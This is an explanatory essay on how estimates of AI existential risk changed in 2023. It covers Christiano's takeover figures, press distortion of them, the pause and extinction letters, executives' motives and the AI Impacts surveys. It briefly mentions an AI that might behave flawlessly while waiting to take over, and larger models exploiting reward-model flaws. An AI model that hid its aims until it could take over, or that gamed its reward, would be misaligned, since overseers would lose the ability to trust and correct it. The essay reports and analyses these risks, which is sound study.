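His question was also much narrower than most. Even before considering AI, he put the chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century far above 2%, because of nuclear war, climate change and other dangers. He expected AI to be involved somehow in any such disaster, since it would be involved in everything else, so he would have given a much higher figure for a catastrophe in which AI played some part.

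Aaronson was not more worried partly because he thought AI might remain a tool, no more able to plot against people than a search engine. He also rejected the practical version of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. He accepted that a superintelligence could care only about making paperclips, but he thought producing one would take some effort, because education has tended to improve people's goals along with their abilities. His evidence was the abolition of slavery and the Second World War, in which the more moral side attracted the better scientists.

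These examples are weak evidence about machines because they all involve humans, who already have some sympathy that education can build on. One reader objected that an AI could know moral facts without internalising them. Aaronson was more persuasive when he pointed out that ChatGPT does not obviously pursue any single goal, and that more powerful systems might not either. Boaz Barak, another computer scientist, added in the comments that current systems do nothing perfectly. An AI that behaved flawlessly for years while it waited for a chance to take over would be very different from them.

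### Christiano's breakdown

Christiano had earlier led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. In late April 2023 he quoted some probabilities on the Bankless podcast and saw that people were misinterpreting them. On 27 April he published "My views on 'doom'", which answers several versions of the question separately. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano’s Doom Model* reproduces his three main figures:

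- 22% for an AI takeover.
- 20% for most people dying within ten years of the first AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.
- 46% for humanity irreversibly messing up its future within the same ten years.

These outcomes overlap, so adding the figures would count some futures twice. His more detailed figures show how they fit together:

| | Most people die within ten years | Most people survive the ten years | Total |
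|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| War, terrorism or similar, with no takeover | 9% | – | 9% |
| Other permanent damage, with no takeover | – | 15% | 15% |
| Total | 20% | 26% | 46% |

The takeover figure consists of 15% for AI systems that humans build and 7% for smarter systems that those AIs build later. The original post gave no deadline for it, but Christiano told a reader that almost all of this risk fell within the ten years, so the table includes it. The 15% in the third row covers futures in which people drive themselves crazy, create a permanent dystopia or make unwise commitments while technology changes very fast.

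AI takeover therefore accounts for slightly less than half of the 46%. Most people are still alive after ten years in more than half of these bad futures, including about half of the takeovers. The main explanation for their survival in the discussion under the post was that AI systems might care about humans a little.

Christiano asked readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures". He said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without any new evidence. Only the 15% for human-built systems had much to do with his job, and he did not recommend deferring even to that.

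Christiano's figures also take into account people's efforts to prevent a disaster. If nobody tried to avoid a takeover, he would put the chance that human-built systems take over at about 50% instead of 15%. One commenter thought catastrophe was at least 95% likely without an effective response from governments and society. Christiano replied that he had very little idea how serious a problem takeover would be, and that arguments for treating it as the default outcome had not persuaded him. He thought someone who found those arguments convincing might reasonably double his takeover figures.

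### How 46% became a "50% chance of doom"

On the podcast, Christiano gave a "50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. Fortune (2023) quoted this on 3 May, along with his estimate of 10–20% for a takeover that leaves most people dead. Headlines included only the larger number. The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says there’s 50% chance AI ends in ‘doom’* appeared the same day and described the danger as the destruction of humanity. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* took the story from Business Insider and also put the 50% in its headline.

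Rounding 46% to 50% is harmless, but a reader of those headlines would naturally conclude that Christiano thought AI had an even chance of killing everyone. In fact, he gave a 20% chance of most people dying from any cause in that period, and an 11% chance of most people dying because of an AI takeover. He had published the full breakdown six days before the first two articles appeared.

The headlines also made it look as if Christiano's estimate had risen, though nothing in his April post suggests that he had become more worried. Alexander gave his estimate as 10–20% in March, which is close to what Christiano himself gave in April for takeover and for mass death. The press reported 50% in May, so anyone who compared the March and May figures might think that GPT-4 had greatly alarmed him. Even people who followed his work closely could be confused. One reader, whose own figure was 80–90%,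 had thought Christiano's was nearer 20% than 50% and was surprised that they disagreed less than that.

### Hendrycks and Leike

Hendrycks wrote in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, quotes the remark. A move from 20% to 80% takes the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, which requires a likelihood ratio of 16. The public evidence from GPT-4 and its predecessors could hardly justify a ratio above 4, so most of the rise must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from a new argument or a lower opinion of how companies and governments would behave. Hendrycks gave no reason in the remark.

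His starting point was also 2021, and he was recalling the 20% later, so he may have reached 60% before ChatGPT was released. His is still the clearest rise among the well-known researchers, but it is uncertain how much of it happened in 2023.

Jan Leike had been head of alignment at OpenAI since 2021. Lists of p(doom) figures usually give his as 10–90%, a range that came from an interviewer. The interviewer said that his own guess was more than 10% and less than 90%, and Leike replied that he would probably give the same range.

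Leike's other interviews are more informative. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, that aimed to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the plan to build a trustworthy AI system that does alignment research about as well as a person, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. Leike told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, that he thought this was "pretty likely" to work. He expected that people would eventually struggle to judge such systems' answers, but he believed that checking work is easier than producing it, and that an AI assistant could make checking easier still. For example, a person who can't find every bug in a long program can usually confirm one that an assistant points out.

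Leike had also looked at Yampolskiy's argument that alignment is impossible and found it unpersuasive, although he couldn't prove it wrong. His optimism suggests a figure in the lower half of the range, but that is an inference. He could have thought alignment was solvable and still doubted that everyone would use the solution.

The If Anyone Builds It website quotes other researchers who gave figures in 2023. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, when an interviewer asked for the chance that AI would kill her before 2100, said 20% "off the top of my head". Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, put the chance of doom at 70%. Without earlier figures from either of them, these don't show whether their estimates had risen. The website is also a campaign site with an obvious reason to choose alarming quotations, so its list can't show what alignment researchers typically believed. It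 includes an estimate from 2011, when Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, answered a question about human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI with "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

### People whose estimates fell

Some people became less worried in 2023. In an Effective Altruism Forum thread about how views had changed that year, one writer reported lowering their estimate from about 30% to about 25%, mainly because GPT-4 had led governments to take AI seriously, which the writer had not predicted. Another writer's estimate had fallen moderately for the same reason, but would have fallen further if AI had not also seemed likely to arrive sooner.

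Their reasoning makes sense if the danger depends on how society responds:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe, given a serious response) × P(serious response) + P(catastrophe, given no such response) × P(no such response).

Suppose someone puts the risk at 10% if governments respond seriously and 40% if they don't. With a one-in-three chance of a serious response, the total is 30%. If that chance rises to one in two, the total falls to 25%, although AI itself seems no safer. Only a surprising response should lower the total in this way, because the original 30% already accounts for the response the person expected.

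*If Anyone Builds It* objects to single p(doom) figures for a related reason. One person may give a high number because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it could but won't. News that governments are acting should reassure the second person much more than the first.

The two forum writers had other reasons. The first thought language models were not very inclined to pursue their own goals, and so had become less worried about misalignment over the next five years and more worried about misuse. This writer was also about to join the British government's AI safety institute, which gave them a personal reason to think well of government efforts. The second was encouraged by how well training on human feedback had worked in ChatGPT. But this writer later quoted a former DeepMind employee who said larger models were better at exploiting flaws in the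 reward model, and concluded that this part of alignment was harder than it had looked.

The second writer also no longer feared that people in AI safety were "cranks", now that Hinton and Bengio shared their concerns. Support from two eminent scientists is some evidence that the danger is real, which should raise estimates of catastrophe, but it also makes a serious response more likely. In another forum discussion, a writer familiar with OpenAI's internal debates reported being more optimistic because of Hinton and Bengio, the warm reception of the pause letter and some progress in alignment research. In March, Alexander had similarly become slightly more hopeful that people would respond to warning signs, because Bing's chatbot had disturbed them so much with what he considered fairly mild offences.

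These answers come from a handful of volunteers, so we can't conclude that estimates fell among alignment researchers in general. But they do show that the same events could change well-informed people's estimates in opposite directions, and that warnings from famous scientists did not raise everyone's estimate.

### Why GPT-4 surprised them less

Of these people, only Hendrycks reported that his estimate had risen. Aaronson, Christiano and Leike disclosed or clarified their views, and the forum writers lowered their estimates. GPT-4 probably changed specialists' estimates so little because they had expected something like it. The first forum writer said the only ability that had really surprised them was handling images as well as text. Leike told 80,000 Hours that the public was bound to notice eventually how good language models had become, and that one could be surprised it had taken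 so long. Some specialists, including a team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center, also had early access to GPT-4.

Alexander's post, written the day before the release, gives these recollections a little support. He wrote that new models appeared every few years and improved by a fairly predictable amount, and that GPT-4 would probably be better than GPT-3.

Even an expected result can shorten a timeline slightly. The second forum writer noted that the longer progress continues as before, the less time remains for an unexpected slowdown before AGI. A specialist who had allowed for such a slowdown would have had to treat GPT-4 as weak evidence against it, even if the model's abilities were no surprise.

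## Two open letters, and the company heads and officials who spoke

Many of the scientists and executives who expressed alarm in 2023 signed an open letter without giving a figure. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology, asked AI companies to pause, and on 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence about extinction. Neither text contains a probability. A few company heads and officials also gave warnings or figures of their own, and some of them had made earlier statements that can be compared with these.

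### What each letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If they did not do so quickly, it called on governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

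The letter's case for the pause rests largely on four questions about whether we should let machines flood the world with propaganda, automate all jobs, develop minds that might eventually replace us, or risk losing control of our civilisation. Someone who worried only about propaganda or jobs could therefore sign without believing that AI might kill everyone. The letter cites OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and the Microsoft "sparks" paper for its claim that AI was starting to compete with humans at general tasks. It also cites Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, but doesn't mention his probability estimate.

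Signatories of the Center for AI Safety's 22-word statement agreed that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. They did not have to support any particular policy. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told *The New York Times* that a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message (Roose, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, 2023).

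A signature under a sentence about extinction is weak evidence of how likely the signer thought extinction was. With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to 8 million expected deaths, which many people would consider reason enough for a global priority. Scott Aaronson, who had given a figure of 2% for a narrow version of the question, signed the same sentence as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought doom nearly certain. Not signing a letter didn't show a lack of worry either. Yudkowsky had declined to sign the pause letter, as Worley noted in *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), and had explained in *Time* that a six-month pause was far too short.

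### How the organisers collected signatures

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the other signatories had no part in drafting it and first heard of it when they were asked to sign. The text leaked before the planned release, and some people maliciously added false names, so the institute tightened its checks.

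The Center for AI Safety took more care, confirming each signature by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton. From there it reached several of the big laboratories, where employees signed it too.

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Date on the text | 22 March 2023 | 30 May 2023 |
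| What signatories supported | A pause of at least six months, safety rules and regulation | Treating extinction risk from AI as a global priority |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Did not sign | All three signed |
| Signatures when it became news | More than 1,000 | More than 350 |

The number of people who signed the pause letter is uncertain. Two MIT students who studied the signatories put it at over 50,000 within two months, but the letter's web page later showed 31,810. The institute may have removed names it couldn't verify. Anyone could sign online, so the total mostly measures public interest.

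Many leading figures who had not signed the first letter signed the second, as Meyer (2023) pointed out on the day it appeared. They had not necessarily become more worried between March and May, since the head of an AI company could agree that the risk of extinction deserved attention and still not want to stop training models for six months.

### Why experts signed the pause letter

The students Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec asked early signatories why they had signed, and reported the answers in *Why They're Worried* (2023), a university course paper that was not peer reviewed. They emailed 143 people: the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, plus nearly every early signatory with a connection to MIT. They received 37 contributions, a response rate of about 26%, and spoke to 21 signatories in person.

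Those who had no time for a half-hour interview could fill in an online form. They rated statements from 1 to 5, including statements on whether AGI was likely within a lifetime and whether accidental misalignment was a greater concern than deliberate misuse. The form had no question about how likely extinction was.

Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and one anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole text. They signed anyway because they thought AI development was moving too fast and wanted to draw attention to this. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, hoped to reach regulators, while the neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter would help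 companies justify being cautious.

Only "a few" shared the letter's focus on existential risk, and Struckman and Kupiec give no exact count. The clearest example is James Koppel, who trains software engineers and argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it has even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. His 1% was a limit on the risk he would accept, not an estimate of the actual risk. Most of the others talked about misinformation, fraud, weapons, job losses, emotional attachment to chatbots and the growing power of a few companies. Vardi told the students that "Doomsday is not upon us", though he declined to say whether it was coming.

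The Future of Life Institute had personally invited many of the early signatories, presumably because it expected them to be sympathetic, so one might have expected more of them to talk about extinction. But people who wanted to explain their disagreements with parts of the letter may have been especially likely to reply. The study has only 37 contributions and gives no count, so it can't establish what proportion of signatories feared extinction, though it does show that one shouldn't assume they all did.

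The students may also have underestimated how many people took extinction seriously, because they asked mainly about people's greatest concerns. In his interview in April, Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward), compared releasing new AI systems to letting the public try out a bridge of an untested design. He also warned that a system may pursue the goal someone gave it in ways they did not foresee. He spent much of the interview on good engineering, but by 30 May he had signed the extinction statement, so he evidently also considered the risk of extinction a global priority.

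### Worries that people had kept private

The introduction to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* says that voicing concerns about the most severe risks can be difficult and that the statement is meant to overcome this obstacle. This purpose bears directly on whether people changed their beliefs or became more open about them. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the same introduction on the day of release, so the Center did not add the explanation later.

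The Center also wanted to create common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. A worried researcher may suspect that some colleagues are worried too, but keep quiet because nobody has said so openly. A public list of names removes that uncertainty. Connor Leahy, the head of Conjecture, made the same point at the time, and Vincent quotes him in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority* as saying that the statement showed it was now "common knowledge" that the threats were real.

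Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private. He thought even people in AI wrongly believed that there were only "a handful of doomers". He was describing pluralistic ignorance, and he had talked to the people involved. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had similarly said that its own letter gave voice to "a huge undercurrent of concern".

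However, both organisations wanted the public to believe that concern was widespread, and Hendrycks named no one who had been silent. Several of the most famous signatories had already made their concern public. Hinton and Bengio had spoken to reporters that spring, Russell had published a book on the subject in 2019, and Shane Legg of DeepMind had answered a question about human extinction in 2011. The description may fit less famous employees of the laboratories better, but it is impossible to say how many of them were worried before ChatGPT without private messages or dated notes from that time.

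Experts also seem to have found it harder to speak about the danger than the public did. The press release for the statement mentions a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. Members of the public could evidently tell a pollster this without much embarrassment, while researchers had colleagues who might think the idea foolish, and executives had customers and investors to worry about.

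### Sam Altman before and after GPT-4

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been warning about extinction since before the company existed. In a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called the development of superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen but less likely to kill every human.

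Altman's argument was close to that of Nick Bostrom, whose book he recommended. He compared a machine that wipes people out while pursuing some other goal to a person who washes bacteria off their hands without ill will. He found it hard to say whether superhuman machine intelligence was ten years away or a hundred. He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to agree that it would be dangerous but assume it was very far off. Hinton and Bengio later said they had been thinking in roughly that way at the time.

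In June 2015 Altman told a conference audience that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime (Galef 2015, *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*). Shin (2023) considers the remark at least partly a joke, and it does sound like one, though taken literally it puts the probability of doom above 50%. Altman was more serious when he added that if he were president he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research.

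In an interview that Bove (2023) reported on 26 January, Altman described the bad case as "lights-out for all of us". OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until seven weeks later, but as head of the company he presumably knew what the model could do. He was clearest about accidental misuse, and stressed that he was not imagining an AI that wakes up and decides to be evil.

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong", and two weeks later he signed the extinction statement. None of these warnings contains a percentage. The ones from 2023 are no stronger than those from 2015, and if anything, he chose his words more carefully once he had a product on the market.

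His audience had changed far more. *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, a magazine profile, reports that his appointment as chief executive in 2019 was barely news. By May 2023 he was meeting the American president. Someone who first heard of him that spring could easily have thought that GPT-4 had caused his fear, although he had published the same fear eight years earlier.

### Other executives and officials

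Several other executives and officials appear in lists of p(doom) figures, but it's hard to tell what most of their numbers show about 2023. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is usually listed at 10–25%. The dated source for that range is a September 2025 report, in which he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a vaguer outcome than extinction. He signed the extinction statement in May 2023, so he took the danger seriously by then, but we can't tell from his signature whether his estimate was already that high.

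Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, ran OpenAI for a few days in November 2023 after its board dismissed Altman. His listed probability of AI catastrophe is 5–50%. The odds at the top of that range are 19 times the odds at the bottom, so GPT-4 could have changed his estimate considerably without moving it outside the range. He gave no well-known earlier figure that would show whether it did.

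Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, the American regulator for competition and consumer protection, is listed at about 15%. She had no AI company to promote. As the AI Now Institute noted, her agency's best-known warning about AI from early 2023 told companies not to make false claims about what their products could do, which is almost the opposite of warning about extinction. She does not seem to have published a figure before, and nothing on record shows what she would have said a year earlier.

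Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, asked participants in a Senate forum on AI for their p(doom). The shorthand had spread from online forums to the Senate, but his question does not reveal what he believed.

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the extinction statement and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". When reporters asked the White House press secretary about the statement, she said the country must first mitigate the risks of AI in order to seize its opportunities. Neither official gave a probability of catastrophe. Sunak's government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park five months after the statement.

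Officials normally take expert advice on technical subjects, and Sunak and the White House were responding to a statement that scientists had signed. So their remarks show how far the warning had spread, but add almost no evidence that it was right.

### Publicity, regulation and self-interest

Many critics thought company heads had their own reasons to talk about extinction. One suggestion was that it advertised their products, since customers may conclude that a program powerful enough to threaten the world can also handle ordinary work such as writing reports. The columnist Brian Merchant had written in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" served Altman's marketing strategy, and the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023) repeated the point when the statement came out.

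Others suspected that the companies wanted to influence regulation. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz called the Center's funding opaque and wondered whether the campaign was linked to executives' calls for new rules. Facebook and other social media companies had earlier asked for regulation and then had a say when governments wrote it. Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch, quoted in Salon (2023), thought it revealing that the heads of the AI giants were so happy to amplify talk of existential risk together.

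A third complaint was that talk of distant dangers drew attention away from present ones. In a post quoted by the Columbia Journalism Review, the linguist Emily Bender accused the companies of pointing at a monster to distract people from data theft, energy use and bias. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute had said the pause letter distracted from regulation and enforcement that were needed immediately.

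Some evidence supports the charge. Altman supported requiring makers of the largest models to hold a government licence, which a rich company can afford more easily than a small competitor. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the letter calling for a pause in their work, but they signed the other one, which committed them to nothing specific. Elon Musk signed the pause letter and was soon reported to be backing a rival chatbot. By July he had launched his own AI company, xAI (Fortune, 2023).

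But a sincere executive might have done all of this too. Someone who believes the technology is dangerous, but expects competitors to build it anyway, has a reason to keep building it and to want rules that bind everyone. The Future of Life Institute made a similar argument in defence of its letter, saying it thought the laboratories would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, also thought companies wouldn't pause, because they didn't trust each other to do the same.

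The best reply to the charge of insincerity is that some of these people had said the same before they had anything to sell. Altman published his blog post before OpenAI was founded, and eight years before GPT-4. Legg gave his answer about extinction in 2011, when DeepMind was a very young company.

This reply has limits. Altman was an investor in 2015 and co-founded OpenAI at the end of that year, and a company that promises to build a dangerous technology carefully benefits if people believe in the danger. An early statement is good evidence that the speaker believed it, but he may still have repeated it more often in 2023 because it had become useful. It is also not evidence about executives who left no such record. The charge hardly applies to the academics, since Bengio ran no AI company and Hinton had left his job at one.

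A signature is weaker evidence of belief when the signer has a commercial reason to sign, but it is still evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an executive believes the risk is serious. If 80% of believers would sign, and 40% of non-believers would sign because it is good for business, a signature raises the probability that he believes it to 67%. If signing had no commercial benefit and only 5% of non-believers would do it, the probability would rise to 94%. Altman's post from 2015 is closer to the second case. Both probabilities concern only the executive's belief, which could be sincere but wrong.

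TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, published in November, conceded that people who feared extinction might have reached their view in good faith, but argued that others with different aims were exploiting them. This argument is more plausible than a general accusation of lying, since a company can use a warning that its own scientists believe.

Some opponents thought the signatories were mistaken but did not question their motives, so an old blog post does not rebut their objection. *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, a letter in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, expressed respect for scientists who had signed the statement but called for a conversation about realistic risks. In July the BCS, the British professional body for computing, organised a letter against what it called the nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords. It had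 already dismissed the proposed pause as unrealistic and helpful to bad actors.

In a later letter, from July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Fortune, 2026). This letter is harder to explain as advertising, because slower development could cost the signatories' employers a great deal of money. However, a slowdown that bound every company would also protect those already ahead.

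## A survey of AI researchers before and after ChatGPT

Signatures and interviews came from people who had chosen to speak, so they can't show whether AI researchers in general became more worried in 2023. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a better test. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023, asking researchers who had published at leading AI venues almost the same questions each time. The average estimate of the risk of extinction hardly changed, although respondents in 2023 expected human-level AI 13 years sooner than those in 2022.

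### The two surveys and their results

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the first survey. AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. Between 12 June and 3 August 2022, it received 738 replies, some partial, a response rate of 17%.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the second survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at any of six venues (the same two conferences, three others and a journal) and offered each person $50. Of those contacted at 18,459 working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied by 24 October 2023.

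In both years, "high-level machine intelligence" meant machines that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assumed that such machines would eventually exist and divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Other questions were about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One randomly chosen group gave the probability that "future AI advances" would cause this, and another gave the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would. In 2023, a third group gave the probability that future AI advances would cause it within 100 years.

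| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from future AI advances | Mean 15.7%, median 5% (149 people) | Mean 16.2%, median 5% (1,321 people) |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from inability to control AI | Mean 20.5%, median 10% (162 people) | Mean 19.4%, median 10% (661 people) |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment from future AI advances within 100 years | Not asked | Mean 14.4%, median 5% (655 people) |
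| "Extremely bad" outcome, given high-level machine intelligence | Mean 14%, median 5% | Mean 9%, median 5% |
| Share of people giving "extremely bad" at least 10% | 48% | 38% |
| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance | 2060 | 2047 |

The fall from 48% to 38% is too large to be sampling error, since the margin of error is about five points. But respondents in 2023 also gave a lower average probability to "extremely good" outcomes, so they had moved towards the middle of the scale, not simply become more hopeful. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9% in a 2016 survey, the same as in 2023, which makes 2022 look like the unusual year.

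Other opinions about the danger were just as steady. In 2022, 69% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and 70% did in 2023. The share had been 49% in 2016, so nearly all of the increase came before ChatGPT. In both 2022 and 2023, 57% thought that alignment, as Stuart Russell had formulated it, was harder than other problems in AI.

### Why the date moved and the risk did not

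Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence barely changed, moving from 2061 to 2060. In the next fourteen months or so, it moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. The direction of this change is fairly secure, although the estimates depended on how the question was asked. Half the respondents gave a year for a set probability, and the other half gave a probability for a set year. In 2023, the 50% point was 17 years away by the first method and 34 years away by the second, but even 34 was less than the previous year's combined figure of 37.

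The size of the change is less certain. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, and their 50% date moved from 2164 to 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the gap of about 70 years between the two answers is hard to defend. Forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as writing a bestseller or folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later.

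Earlier arrival dates for such machines need not have raised the risk figures, because none of the risk questions that AI Impacts asked in both years had a deadline. Answers to a question about extinction by 2047 would probably have risen. The 2022 forecast gave such machines a 10% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060, which implies roughly a one-third chance by 2047. The 2023 forecast put the chance by 2047 at one half. For someone who thinks the machines have a 10% chance of causing extinction, and would do so soon after arriving or not at all, the risk by 2047 rises from about 3% to 5%.

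The 100-year limit doesn't make much difference because both dates fall well within it. This may be why respondents given that limit in 2023 had a mean answer only about two points lower than those given no limit.

One might still have expected some increase, because the earlier arrival of advanced AI would leave less time for safety research. The respondents may not have made that connection, or governments' new interest in AI may have reassured them enough to offset it. In 2023, about 55% of the 671 people who answered a question on the subject also thought that concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

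One would expect this pattern if ChatGPT and GPT-4 were mainly evidence about timelines. It also fits the idea that people became more willing to voice beliefs they already held. Months before ChatGPT was released, almost half of the 2022 respondents had anonymously given at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, so many of the estimates that made news in 2023 were no higher than those already common in the field.

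Imitation explains the results less well, because by October 2023 these researchers had had months to hear Hinton's warnings and read the statement on extinction, yet their average estimate had not risen. Imitation could still have influenced the much smaller number of people who spoke publicly.

A few individuals could also have changed their minds greatly without noticeably moving the survey's mean. Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks are both on the list of 2023 respondents who agreed to let AI Impacts name them. But among 1,321 answers, a rise of about 60 points, like the one Hendrycks reported, adds less than 0.05 points to the mean.

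### How large a rise the surveys could have missed

The weakest part of the comparison is the small number of people who answered the extinction questions in 2022. Their answers also varied enormously. For the first wording, the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 22.1 points in 2022 and 23 points in 2023. Dividing it by the square root of the number of answers gives the standard error, which measures how far a sample's mean is likely to be from the true one:

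- 2022: 22.1 / √149 ≈ 1.8 points
- 2023: 23 / √1,321 ≈ 0.6 points

The mean probability rose by 0.5 percentage points between the surveys. The 95% range for the real change runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 4. For the version of the question about control, the range is from a fall of about 6 points to a rise of about 3. These results are good evidence that the average did not double, but they are also consistent with a modest increase.

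Some critics thought the extinction questions had few answers because most respondents had skipped them. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, explains that each question went to a random fraction of respondents so that the survey could ask more questions. In 2023, 96% of the people who saw a typical question answered it. This is a good reply to the suspicion that only worried people answered, but random selection doesn't make an estimate based on 149 answers any more precise.

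The medians are even less sensitive to change than the means, because people tend to answer in round numbers. Suppose 40% of researchers answer below 5%, 20% answer exactly 5%, and 40% answer above it. Nearly a tenth of all researchers could then move from 1% to 20% without changing the median. The mean would rise by just under 2 points, a change that could easily go undetected in a sample as small as the one from 2022. A tenth of the field is far more people than the number who made public statements.

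The surveys compared groups, so rises in some people's estimates could also have cancelled out falls in others'. The spread of answers is a little evidence against this, because it would probably have widened if many researchers had moved in opposite directions. In both years, the middle half of answers spanned 19 points for the first wording and 29 points for the second.

Surveying researchers from more venues in 2023 seems to have made little difference. Grace and colleagues looked separately at 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and in the comparisons they made, this group's opinions were very similar to those of the whole sample. However, the 2022 respondents may by chance have been unusually worried, as their high mean for "extremely bad" outcomes might suggest. The true average before ChatGPT would then have been lower than 15.7%, and the surveys would not have shown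 a small rise that took place.

### How much the wording mattered

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause human extinction, so extinction from that cause can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet respondents gave it a higher probability in both 2022 and 2023. In 2022, AI Impacts suggested that this might be chance, since different people had answered the two questions, or the representativeness heuristic, the tendency to find a more detailed story more likely. In the larger 2023 samples, the means still differed by about 3 percentage points, more than twice the standard error of the difference, which makes chance a poor explanation.

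The same respondents gave inconsistent answers to different questions. In 2023, nearly all of them answered both the question with five outcomes and one of the three questions about extinction or disempowerment. They gave "extremely bad" outcomes a mean probability of 9%, but their mean across the other three questions was about 17%. The survey gives extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome, so the broader category should have received at least as high a probability. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes may have led people to leave less for the last one. The average differed far more between questions than between 2022 and 2023.

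An experiment by the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues discuss, raises a more fundamental doubt. College graduates gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI researchers who write 5% may also mean a tiny probability.

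AI Impacts replies that a person who thinks the chance is 0.0001% but feels they must enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. The 2022 answers support this, because a quarter of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes 0%. Many others gave 10% or more, and it is unlikely that they all meant a minute chance. People who had thought a lot about the social effects of such machines also gave somewhat higher figures than people who had thought little. If the figures were a simple mistake with small numbers, one might expect reflection to lower them.

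These wording problems are a strong reason not to treat 5% or 16% as a measurement of the risk, or even of exactly what researchers believe. They distort the comparison between years less, since respondents saw the same wording each time and would probably have misread it in the same ways.

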